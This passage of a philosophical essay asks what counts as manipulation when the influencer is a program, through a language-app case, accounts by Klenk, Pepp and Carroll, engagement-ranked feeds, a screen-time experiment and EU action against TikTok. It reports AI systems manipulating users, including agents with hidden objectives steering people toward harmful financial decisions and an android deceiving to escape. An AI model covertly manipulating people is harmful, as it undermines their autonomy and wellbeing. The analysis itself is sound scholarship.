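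One could reply that the model leaves out what distinguishes the two stories. Bob's new preferences presumably depend on false beliefs, and he may have become worse at weighing evidence, while the woman on the couch has only got up and discovered that she feels better. Carroll and colleagues accept that the problem arises partly because the description is incomplete, but they doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in practice. This is a problem for a designer who needs a formula, but less so for a self-guidance account, which doesn't treat total approval as decisive.

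### If there are no settled goals

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that even a fuller description would separate guidance from manipulation. He argues that people don't know what they want in the long run and work it out as they go, so there is no finished set of goals for judging whether an adviser has helped someone or diverted her. We can't solve this by comparing what she wants now with what she would have wanted if the adviser had kept quiet, since plain true information also changes what people want. We also can't require the adviser not to care what the person ends up thinking, because someone who explains a difficult idea well has to notice where the listener is confused and keep trying until her mind changes.

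Byrnes also suggests why the distinction seems clear to us. We feel that a person has been manipulated when her action comes from someone else's free will instead of her own, and we imagine free will as something without causes. But everybody's desires have causes. The better an adviser can predict a person's response to each thing he might say, the harder it is to say that any of the results are her doing and not his. Byrnes adds that "counsel" and "manipulation" partly express approval and disapproval of the same activity. He tentatively concludes that manipulation has no precise definition that would help anyone build a safe AI.

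The diagnosis seems to prove less than he suggests. Douglas's contrast between pointing out rain clouds and stimulating someone's brain doesn't depend on uncaused choices, and it holds even if someone can predict both results perfectly. Similarly, a lie is still a lie when the liar knows exactly what the listener will do.

The point about unsettled goals is harder to answer. Consider a student who could be happy in either medicine or music. Her aunt, a doctor, invites her to the hospital on Saturdays, and her violin teacher invites her to concerts. Both are honest and hope to win her over, and her choice may depend on who gets more of her Saturdays. She will be glad of the result either way, and there may be no fact about which life she wanted all along. Most people would not accuse the aunt or the teacher of manipulating her. If they are right, the reason must be how the two treated her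 while her goal was unsettled, since she had no settled goal for either of them to lead her to.

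## Whose ends count when the influencer is a machine

In Ana's five cases, a program could pick her exercises and write her alerts instead of a person at the company. It would try different exercises on thousands of learners, record how much advertising money each exercise brought in, and show the highest-earning ones more often. The managers would have chosen the goal but might never have looked at an exercise. If the program ended up showing exercises that teach badly, as in case (c), nobody would have decided that Ana should learn less.

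Harnessing influence serves an end the influencer has chosen, but here it is hard to say who the influencer is. The managers have an end but did not choose the influence, and the program that selected it may not have ends at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the same problem for manipulation in general. An algorithm that tries out content, layouts and notifications, and keeps whatever increases some targeted behaviour, could easily arrive at influences we would call manipulation if a person had picked them.

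### If manipulation requires intent

On Renzo's account, a manipulator must intend to make a person's apparent reasons diverge from her actual ones. The program has no intentions, so it does not manipulate Ana, regardless of how it affects her Spanish.

Noggle's 1996 account reaches the same verdict for an odder reason, because it judges whether influence is manipulative by what the influencer considers ideal for the other person. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, tests this with a man called Egon, who sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state when they are most useful to him. Egon lies to people and plays on their feelings, but he never leads anyone away from what he thinks is ideal for them, so on Noggle's account he can't manipulate anybody. Werner finds this implausible.

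A program that maximizes revenue is a bit like Egon, except that it has no beliefs. If we treat its goal as its view of what is ideal for Ana, then the ideal Ana sees as many advertisements as possible, and the program never leads her astray. If we say that it has no view about her, then there is no ideal for it to lead her away from.

We could try giving "intent" a meaning that fits machines. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a definition that Henry Ashton, one of its authors, based on criminal law. On this definition, a system intends a result of its action if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that the action will cause it, and benefits from it. The program could intend that Ana spend more minutes on the app, because it records the minutes. But it could not intend that her Spanish stay poor unless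 it could also observe her Spanish. A company could therefore avoid testing learners so that its program never counts as intending to hold them back.

Some philosophers hold that manipulation requires intent and use another name for what machines do. The encyclopedia cites Sven Nyholm, who writes of "manipulation-like" influences. That may be the right way to use the word "manipulation", but we would still need to know which influences are manipulation-like.

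### Explaining why an influence is there

Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson drop the intent requirement in their paper "Manipulative Machines". A shorter version of their argument, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), begins with an imaginary Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that people will find interesting, as measured by viewing time and clicks. The engineer doesn't foresee that, after some training, the algorithm will show Americans of all political views far-right videos that call for insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathize, and others are repelled but can't look away.

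Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses people's rational decision-making is too broad, although it might explain how the algorithm could manipulate these viewers. Daniel, for example, is three months sober and has recently left a destructive relationship built on drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he is suddenly desperate to get drunk. The stranger has changed his desires without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him.

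Pepp and her co-authors therefore add that an influence that tends to bypass people's rational decision-making is manipulation only if that tendency partly explains why the influence is there. The algorithm shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to, whereas the stranger's face isn't explained by its effect on Daniel. The encyclopedia lists theirs among the views that technologies manipulate only in a looser sense, but the short version goes further and calls the algorithm itself the manipulator.

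Even with the extra condition, this view may count too many things as manipulation. It implies that newborn babies manipulate their parents by crying, since a baby's cry probably sounds the way it does partly because, over evolutionary time, that sound got adults to respond before they had thought about it.

The condition does not cover cases (c) and (d), because the exercises work through Ana's reasoning and don't bypass it. But the idea behind the condition is useful on its own. An effect can function as an end, even if nobody has it in mind, when it explains why the influence is there. Ana sees these exercises because they earn money. Her learning is a side effect, though a fortunate one in (d). Making money is also the company's end, since the company told the program to maximize money and collects it. Instagram's imaginary engineer, by contrast, wanted to interest people, but the algorithm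 selected for viewing time, so the videos serve an end that was not quite his.

### Carelessness about reasons

In *(Online) manipulation*, Michael Klenk (2021) defends a definition on which a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it. The manipulator would have used the method even if it had revealed none. He may still care whether she *has* reasons. Parents, for example, may care a great deal that their child has good reason to put on a coat, and still use whatever method gets the coat on.

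Klenk wants to allow for manipulation in plain sight. His character Zaire works in online marketing and knows exactly how advertisers target people. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She had not planned on having children and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk thinks the advertisers manipulate her even though she understands what they are doing.

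A company that picks exercises purely by revenue manipulates Ana on this definition in both (c) and (d), since it would have picked them whether or not they revealed anything to her. The buzz in (e) may also count as manipulation. Even if Ana asked for it at eight o'clock, the company uses it because it gets her to open the app, and it reveals very little. Klenk could accept this, because he considers manipulation a morally neutral concept and suspects that it is often permissible. But then Ana can't use the definition to decide which of these influences she should complain about.

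It is also unclear whether a program can be careless. A falling rock can't consider anyone's reasons, but we don't call it careless. Klenk had argued that machines are manipulative precisely because they can't care about our reasons. In a note to a later chapter, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk is no longer sure whether this makes them manipulative or means that the concept doesn't apply to them at all.

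A more recent definition avoids the problem by leaving out attitudes. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence aimed at a particular goal, where the purpose of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of means. A program's influence can meet this definition. Klenk's view is close to the one Pepp and her co-authors give in "Manipulative Machines", since both depend on why the influence is there. But "Manipulative Machines" requires the tendency to bypass reason to be part of the explanation, while Klenk requires only that revealing reasons not be part of it, so his definition includes (d) and theirs excludes it.

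### What the company should have noticed

Marcia Baron's manipulator is a person but need not be scheming. In a 2014 essay that the encyclopedia quotes, Baron requires only "a combination of intent and recklessness". The manipulator aims to get someone to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it, perhaps without realizing that he is doing this. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who give her too little attention. The gifts seem to be an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this.

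This changes the verdict on a company that sorts exercises by revenue without considering what Ana assumes. On Renzo's account, the company resembled Al with his reckless joke about the bomb. But Al wasn't trying to get Esther, who overheard the joke, to do anything, whereas the company is trying to get Ana to keep using the app. It doesn't look into how the program achieves this, so its conduct is very nearly what Baron describes.

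It is harder to show that the Instagram engineer is reckless. Recklessness usually means disregarding a known risk, and on the first day he doesn't know of any. If he has spent a month reading reports about what people are watching and leaves the algorithm running, he is reckless. The encyclopedia mentions a looser standard, on which an algorithm is manipulative if its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. By that standard, his algorithm might be manipulative on the first day. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) likewise suggests that we could attribute intention to an AI system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention, or its foreseeable effects, and compares the last to negligence.

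These standards are good for deciding whom to blame but less good for describing what happened to the viewers. A viewer in the first week and a viewer in the fifth watched the same videos for the same reasons, regardless of what the engineer had read in between.

### The manipulated person's side

In the chapter on injustice, Klenk distinguishes manipulating someone from being manipulated. He proposes that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. In the film *Ex Machina*, an android, Ava, pretends to love an engineer, Caleb, so that he will help her escape, and then leaves him to die. Klenk thinks we can say that Caleb was manipulated without knowing whether Ava has intentions. Similarly, Othello's complaint would be the same if Iago turned out to be an android.

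An injustice can occur without a culprit. Klenk takes an example from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who points out that people can suffer an injustice because their society has no words for what is happening to them, as with sexual harassment before the term existed. This can happen without anyone keeping the words from them.

The phrase "in the right way" excludes some cases. David Enoch imagines a woman whose kidnapper keeps her in a cellar with almost nothing but a piano. She plays to pass the time and comes to love it. The kidnapping led to her passion, but Klenk does not count the passion as manipulated, because she might have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice. He admits he has no full theory of which explanations count.

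Klenk's account gives a sensible result for Natalie, since a storm can't do anyone an injustice. But Klenk also applies it to underpasses so low that they prevent some residents from reaching a public beach, and concludes that the city's architecture manipulates those residents. It seems more accurate to say that the architecture shuts them out, because they know where they want to go and have made no mistake about how to get there.

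Like Gibert, Klenk needs a list of what people are entitled to, and he would also find little to object to in (d) once Ana has read the help page. If the company in (c) conceals how it chooses exercises, and Ana is entitled to know, she may be manipulated even though no one set out to mislead her. Klenk accepts that this can leave nobody to blame for the manipulation, and says we should focus on the duty to prevent such cases. Pepp and her co-authors similarly expect companies to take precautions before releasing their algorithms.

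### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In a 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues made an early attempt to organize these options for engineers. They described manipulation by AI systems along four axes (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and explained why each is hard to measure, but did not choose a definition.

A system has an incentive to do something, in their sense, if doing it increases the reward the system receives in training. They analyse incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows lead from a system's decisions, through the things those decisions affect, to the quantity it maximizes. The system has an incentive to control anything on such a path. In Ana's case, a path runs from the choice of exercises through her enthusiasm to the advertising money. If the program maximizes revenue per evening, her fluency hardly matters. If it maximizes revenue over three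 years, a second path runs through her fluency, because fluent people tend to stop using language apps, so the program has an incentive to keep her from becoming fluent. The program won't necessarily act on an incentive, since it may have too little data to find the strategy.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, a person who knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded, and one who knows and doesn't assent has been coerced. Zaire's case is hard to fit into this division because she knows about the advertisements and doesn't assent to them, but nobody has coerced her.

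Judging harm requires comparing how a person fared with how they would have fared otherwise, and for Ana the alternative could be a rival app, a textbook, or no Spanish at all. We can't avoid choosing among these alternatives by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a program that orders mathematics exercises to help pupils learn more is supposed to change what they believe, and would be useless if it didn't.

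Later work has used parts of this scheme. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applied incentive, intent and covertness to the European Union's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but warned that covertness is an imperfect proxy for manipulation. Other definitions still rely on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from them. It cites a study by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people toward harmful financial and emotional decisions without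 being told which tactics to use.

In that study, the researchers supplied the end and the agents came up with the means. A definition based on hidden objectives suits the study well, but it would miss a company that states its objective on a help page. In the concealed version of (c), Ana also falls between the safety report's categories of manipulation and persuasion, because she endorses what she is doing without fully understanding how the company influences her.

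Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than we ordinarily apply to humans. If that is right, it matters less whether "manipulation", a word we developed for people's conduct, fits a program exactly.

### Five questions

The following questions combine ideas from the accounts so far, and no single author proposes them as a test. They apply equally to people and programs because none of them is about what the influencer was thinking.

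1. Does the influence run through a motive the person has?
2. Does she endorse that motive, and would she endorse its use on learning how it works?
3. Does she respond to her reasons as well as before?
4. Whose end selects the influence, and would the influence continue if it stopped serving her?
5. Did the influence produce her endorsement?

The second half of question 4 seems less strange when applied to a program than to the shopkeeper and her boots. Staff can give the program records in which the most lucrative exercises teach the least, and see which exercises it selects. The program also serves thousands of learners, so what would have happened to Ana in that case is probably happening to someone else. The most lucrative exercises may suit Ana but hold back a learner who makes different mistakes.

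Looking only at the program's stated goal is not enough. Carroll and colleagues point out that repeated retraining and tuning can push even a system with short-term goals toward whatever is most profitable in the long run. If staff keep the version that earns the most each month, their choices help select how the system influences people.

| Ana's case | 1. Her own motive? | 2. Endorses the motive, and its use? | 3. Responds to reasons as well? | 4. Whose end, and would it continue? | 5. Produced her endorsement? |
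|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Lies about progress | Yes, her wish to learn | Motive yes, use no | No, she plans with false information | Company's; yes | No |
| (b) Guilt-inducing alerts | Yes, guilt | Neither | No, if she answers by compulsion | Company's; yes | No |
| (c) Lucrative exercises that teach less | Yes, her wish to learn | Motive yes; use only if she accepts slower lessons | Yes if she knows how the company chooses; otherwise probably not | Company's; yes | No |
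| (d) Lucrative exercises that teach as well | Yes, her wish to learn | Motive yes; use probably | Yes | Company's; yes if only revenue counts, no if the company rules out worse teaching | No |
| (e) Reminders she asked for | Yes, her wish to learn | Both | Yes, perhaps better | Hers; no | No |

A "no" to question 3 is enough to make an influence undermining, whatever the other answers are and however pleased Ana is with it. If the answer is "yes" and the end is the company's, the influence is pure harnessing. Whether to call that manipulation is still open to dispute, but the dispute is now mostly about question 4, which is where Gorin and Renzo disagree about (d).

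The answer to question 5 is "no" in every row because Ana wanted to learn Spanish before she installed the app. In the version where the company cultivated her interest, the answer would be "yes", and her approval under question 2 would count for much less.

The answers can also change while the app is in use. Suppose the company lets its program adjust the wording and timing of the reminders in (e), and the program keeps whatever gets the most people to open the app. Ana asked for a reminder at 8:00. By spring it arrives at 10:40, with a message that her cartoon tutor has been waiting all day. Nobody at the company decided to make her feel guilty, and the company still has an accurate record that she asked for reminders.

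## Recommender systems that optimise for engagement

A social media platform has millions of posts to choose from each time somebody opens the app. It chooses with a recommender system, which is software that selects and ranks content for each user by predicting how that user will respond. Large platforms train these systems mainly on engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time. Engagement reflects both the interests that users value and the habits that they regret.

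### From prediction to feed

In *Recommended Selves* (2025), Brown describes how recommender systems usually choose posts, following an account by Luke Thorburn, Priyanjana Bengani and Jonathan Stray. The software first removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules. It then narrows the millions that remain to about 500 that might interest the user, scores each one, and sorts them. A last pass adjusts the order, for example so that one person's posts don't fill the screen.

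A simplified version of the score looks like this:

Score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this post, and the number in front of each term is its weight. With these weights, a one-in-ten chance that she shares a post counts as much as the certainty that she likes it. The terms with plus signs predict what she will do, while those with minus signs estimate what sort of post it is. The formula includes the negative terms because, as Thorburn and his co-authors put it, no real platform optimizes solely for engagement.

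The predictions come mostly from past behaviour, especially how people with similar histories responded to similar posts. Whatever the user does next becomes new data. If she watches a video about sourdough to the end, the predictions change for her and, slightly, for everyone with a similar history.

### Three videos

Suppose a platform can show a viewer two of three videos. It has predicted how many minutes she will watch of each, and it has asked earlier viewers the next day whether they were glad they watched. The numbers are invented.

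| Video | Predicted minutes | Share of viewers glad afterwards | Minutes × share glad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 20% | 1.8 |
| B | 4 | 80% | 3.2 |
| C | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |

Ranking by minutes gives the order A, C, B, with C a close second. Ranking by minutes times the share glad gives C, B, A, with C well ahead. The platform would therefore show C under either rule, with A under the first and B under the second. Showing B instead of A reduces total viewing by five minutes, from 17 to 12.

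So a feed can make money from people's interests without working against them. Video C closely resembles Ana's case (d), where the lucrative exercises taught as well as any others. The problem is video A, which differs from C in a system that records only minutes watched just by scoring slightly higher. After showing A and recording nine minutes, the system will also predict more viewing for similar videos.

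Multiplying by the share of viewers who were glad is a crude correction. A may have been exactly right for the 20% who were glad of it, so a better system would predict gladness for each viewer instead of using the average. Rewarding minutes is also strange even when people are glad, because someone who wants to know how to bleed a radiator is better off with a four-minute video than an eight-minute one.

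### What watching leaves out

Brown argues that the difficulty with A is part of the design of current recommenders. He writes about authenticity, and one dimension of it is acting on desires that one endorses in Frankfurt's sense, which he calls volitional alignment.

Suppose someone scrolling through videos stops at one for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more of them. It may have caught his eye even though he thinks such videos are a waste of time, or he may have watched it because he hated it. He may not have watched it at all, because his spouse had started talking to him. The platform records twelve seconds in every case. Brown compares this with the economist Amartya Sen's argument, made in the 1970s, against inferring people's preferences from their choices. An observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether she is enjoying a well-earned reward or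 feeling ashamed that she bought another pack.

Brown concludes that recommenders which rely on such signals foster misalignment "by design". The argument shows that twelve seconds of viewing can't reveal a second-order desire. It doesn't show how often what people watch differs from what they endorse watching, and for videos like C the two mostly match. Some behaviour is also much more deliberate than a pause in scrolling. When a user searches for a subject, saves a lecture for Sunday or deletes the app, she gives the company a good deal of evidence about what she wants to want. Brown's complaint therefore seems strongest against the use of clicks and viewing time, which involve hardly any thought, and weaker against the use of behavioural evidence in general.

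### How much use people would rather do without

Brown relies on an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) for evidence that people's use diverges from their considered wishes. For *Digital Addiction*, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The economists focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

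They define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today increases demand for it tomorrow. Self-control problems mean that people use more today than they would have chosen in advance. The experiment had a separate, randomly assigned treatment for each.

To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. These participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

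To measure self-control, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits for each app. Limits took effect the next day, and in most cases participants could not immediately override them. Participants were not pressured to set limits, though the surveys encouraged them to choose limits that matched their stated ideal. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, and 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits to the final weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limit function for three weeks. A person who expected to stick to her plans anyway would have little reason to pay for it.

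Allcott and his co-authors fitted an economic model to these results. It predicts that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less a day. This is more than the 22-minute reduction from the limits because, in the model, excess use on one day also strengthens the habit. The estimate depends on assumptions about demand and how habits fade. The participants were also volunteers who took part in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic. The researchers suspect that the limits would have had less effect if the surveys had not guided people through setting them.

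Participants varied widely around that average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song 2026), a policy brief published five years later, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes a day for 13%. About 42% had said at the start that they did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. Cutting down helped people a little. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people concentrated better, and neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. People can also overuse a product and still get substantial value from it, according to the brief.

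Someone who pays to have her phone lock her out of Instagram is a mild version of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, except that she has found something that works. But a person doesn't always endorse what she would have chosen in advance. She might plan to spend half an hour on Instagram and be delighted to have spent an hour messaging a school friend who had just found her.

The experiment also left the feeds unchanged while varying payments and limits, so it can't show how much of the 48 minutes is due to ranking by engagement and how much to carrying a phone everywhere. The six apps included web browsers, which don't rank anything. The brief calls for research on the closely related distinction between addictive features, which people would rather not have if they chose in advance, and features that are simply engaging. Both increase the time people spend, much as A and C both do well on minutes.

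### Asking people what they want

If behaviour is poor evidence of what people endorse, platforms could ask them. Brown describes several ways of doing this. A platform could send short surveys and adjust each user's ranking to the answers. It could let users plug in a ranking service from another organization, such as a group of universities that vouches for its news sources, an arrangement that Francis Fukuyama calls middleware. Or users could tell a chatbot what they want to see more of.

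An obvious obstacle is that people tend to ignore the controls they already have. Brown, who takes this finding from Stray and his colleagues, cautions that it concerns controls like "See fewer posts like this", not the more ambitious proposals. The experiment gives another reason for caution, because 89% of people set limits when the researchers made them easy to find and guided people through them. Most platforms and phones also offer limits, but in settings menus where few people look, and most of the built-in tools let users override a limit immediately. The researchers also tried versions of their app that made people wait two, five or 20 minutes before extending a limit. The idea is that people are less tempted when deciding about their use a few minutes from now than when deciding about the next video, so their choice will be closer to the one they would make on reflection.

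Stated preferences can also mislead. In every survey, the control group underestimated how much they would use the apps over the next three weeks, by about six minutes a day on average, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. Brown notes that psychologists have found that people construct some preferences only when asked. Many people also save long lists of documentaries that they sincerely mean to watch but never will. A feed based on those lists would bore them, and their boredom might be justified.

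People also can't ask for something they don't yet know they would value. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realized she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". Brown counts this as a gain in self-understanding, the other dimension of authenticity in his account. If the services had shown her only what she requested, she would probably not have seen these recommendations.

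But such discoveries can be false. Brown invents Farah, a progressive Muslim who notices that her feed is full of content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like one of them, and starts seeing less of her conservative relatives. But the recommender may have picked those posts because of where in London she lives. If it had shown her that "users like you" meant her neighbours, she could have dismissed the comparison. Brown therefore wants recommenders to show which similarities they rely on, but admits that nobody yet knows how to explain the most complex systems in terms ordinary users would understand.

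Ranking by gladness also runs into Bob's problem with the conspiracy theories, since the system has an incentive to change what makes people glad.

### Autonomy without a manipulator

Brown mostly discusses what recommenders fail to measure. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, asks whether the companies that run them do anything wrong, and argues that "manipulation" is a poor place to start.

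In his main example, Alice logs into Sharely, an invented social network, one evening. She sees photographs of her friends at parties and clubs, and becomes dissatisfied with spending so many evenings at home. Then an advertisement for concert tickets appears. She vaguely likes one of the bands, messages a friend, and buys two tickets. Sharely's algorithm showed her the photographs before the advertisement because it has learned that users like Alice tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photographs, especially in the evening.

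His reason is the familiar difficulty of finding someone with the right intention. He adds that a company controls its public statements too tightly for them to be good evidence of its intentions, and that perhaps no individual employee foresaw what would happen to people like Alice. Graff thinks Pepp and her co-authors move in the right direction by looking instead at what explains the influence, but he objects that it is often impossible to say why a neural network produced a particular result. That objection is only partly convincing. We can know that clicks explain why the advertisement is there without knowing how the network works internally. But we may not know whether Alice's insecurity explains the clicks, and the charge of manipulation would require that it does.

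Graff's alternative, the autonomy risk view, holds that online influence is *pro tanto* wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. He compares the company to a negligent landlord. People who expose others to asbestos wrong them whatever they intended and whether or not anyone falls ill. Graff objects more to the usual analysis than to the word "manipulation", and stays neutral on whether such influence is also manipulation.

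Graff gives two conditions of autonomy to explain what is at risk. One is the capacity to act for normative reasons, which are roughly what Renzo calls actual reasons. Feeds can interfere with this capacity by showing people fake news or aiming advertisements at irrational fears.

The other condition is coherence, which requires a person's decisions to fit, often enough, with her commitments, projects and plans. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. A good concert is a sound reason to go out, and missing one evening of study makes no difference. But if the feed detects that she is insecure most evenings and offers her something popular to do each time, she may never learn French, even though she has a good reason for each outing.

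Graff distinguishes two ways this can happen. An influencer can *induce* a mood in which certain reasons look especially strong, or *exploit* an existing mood by choosing the right moment. Neither is always wrong. Noggle's speaker, who described starving children so that a listener would give their suffering its proper weight, induced a mood and did nothing objectionable. In Graff's variation, the listener has little money to give, has thought for a long time about where it should go, and has settled on protecting the natural environment. If the speaker knows this and describes the children anyway, the same speech looks like interference.

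A platform doesn't know that Alice means to learn French. Graff thinks it can still foresee the general effect, because its algorithms detect users' moods from details such as scrolling and cursor movements, and use any mood that is profitable. He cites an internal Facebook document, leaked in 2017, according to which the company could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements.

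The coherence condition covers something that Renzo's account leaves out. Alice may judge every reason correctly, and so not fall short in the way Renzo's manipulated people do, yet the feed has gradually come to determine what her evenings are for. The condition also explains why Ana has so little to complain about in case (d), since the company's exercises push her further in a direction she had already chosen.

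But the condition may protect plans that people would be better off dropping. Alice might be happier going to concerts, and she might be keeping her plan to learn French only because she once announced it. Graff accepts that an autonomous person may revise her plans in the light of experience, and he asks only that she follow up on a decision or knowingly revoke it. In practice it could be hard, even for Alice, to tell whether she has revoked her decision or has just stopped getting round to it.

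Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen have objected to accounts like Graff's on the grounds that people often fall short of autonomy for accidental reasons, with no platform involved. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, and that algorithms target individual weaknesses in a way that ordinary life does not. The strength of this reply depends on how well the targeting works. Graff says that his examples are illustrations, not comprehensive evidence, and describes the findings on social media and self-esteem as somewhat inconclusive. The screen-time experiment supports him on how long people stay on the apps, but it is not evidence about what they then buy or how they spend their evenings once they put the phone down.

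### One feed and three users

The answers to the five questions from Ana's cases differ between people using the same feed. The example here uses three invented users of a video app that ranks purely by predicted minutes watched.

Owen opens the app at eleven at night to answer one message and is still swiping at one in the morning. He does this most nights and wishes he didn't. Marta restores old chairs. Her feed has adapted to this interest and shows her videos about joints and glues that she tries out at the weekend. Felix wanted to get fit and watched a few exercise videos. Over a year, his feed showed him steadily leaner men. He now weighs his food, wants to look like them, and is proud of wanting to.

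| Question | Owen | Marta | Felix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the influence run through a motive the person has? | Yes, an urge to see the next video | Yes, her interest in furniture | Yes, his wish to be lean |
| 2. Does the person endorse the motive, and its use? | Neither | The motive, and probably its use | The motive; its use is uncertain |
| 3. Does the person respond to reasons as well as before? | No | Yes | Unclear |
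| 4. Whose end selects the influence, and would it continue if it stopped serving the person? | The platform's; yes | The platform's; yes | The platform's; yes |
| 5. Did the influence produce the endorsement? | There is none | No | Largely |

The feed undermines Owen's self-guidance, because he keeps swiping even though he knows he has a good reason to sleep. It purely harnesses Marta's self-guidance, because the platform sells her attention to advertisers while she gets better at chairs. She should perhaps not rely on this, since the feed would switch to videos of furniture auctions if they kept her watching longer, even if they taught her nothing. Her next few months might then look more like Ana's case (c).

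Felix is the hard case. His pride in his new aim can't count for much, because the feed helped to produce it. Whether the feed has undermined his self-guidance depends on question 3, which we can't answer without knowing more about him. If he eats more when he is ill, and could give up the aim after a bad blood test, he may only have acquired a demanding hobby. If he explains away every sign that he is harming himself, he responds to his reasons less well than he did a year ago, and his enthusiasm makes the problem worse.

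The answers to question 4 are identical because one program with one rule serves all three. An engineer who looked only at the rule could not tell whether it was helping Marta or keeping Owen awake. But the company could find out, because it knows who is watching at one in the morning and could ask them whether they want to be. Under the autonomy risk view, the company is responsible for Owen even if it has never heard of him, because it is predictable that some users will be like him and the company could do something about it.

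### Addictive design in law

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban does not apply to practices that EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection already covers. The most direct legal challenge to feeds so far rests on duties to assess and reduce risk rather than on Article 25.

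In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, published preliminary findings against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). According to Stokel-Walker (*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026), the Commission was concerned that constantly rewarding users with new content could push them into "autopilot mode", which is a fair description of Owen. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July the Commission turned to Facebook and Instagram (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

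On 6 November the Commission issued further preliminary findings, this time about what TikTok's "For You" feed shows people. Officials told journalists that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender before (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). The Commission alleges that the feed creates "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a few videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. It says the system treats repeated viewing of such videos as "positive signs of interest" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*). This is very nearly Brown's objection to the twelve seconds. TikTok disputes these findings too.

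Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that Article 34 of the Act obliges very large platforms to assess the risks their recommenders create, and that Article 35 obliges them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok did neither properly. The Commission does not have to show that anyone at TikTok meant to make users miserable, or that any single video broke the rules, since the harm can come from repetition.

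In its 2025 risk report, TikTok describes "dispersion models" that avoid showing a run of similar videos on themes that are harmless once but may become a problem with repeated viewing. Isola points out that the report doesn't say how much repetition the company tolerates. TikTok supports its rating of the remaining risk partly with the number of videos it removed for breaking its policies on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that break no policy, so the number of removals can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video in a row on the same theme. Isola makes a similar complaint about TikTok's user tools, because the company measures how many people adopt them and not whether they work. The experiment with time limits shows that a company could measure the effect by giving a tool to some users at random and comparing their use with everyone else's.

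American courts have also treated the matter as one of carelessness. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.* found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. According to the brief by Allcott and colleagues, thousands of social media addiction cases had been filed, and this was the first to reach trial.

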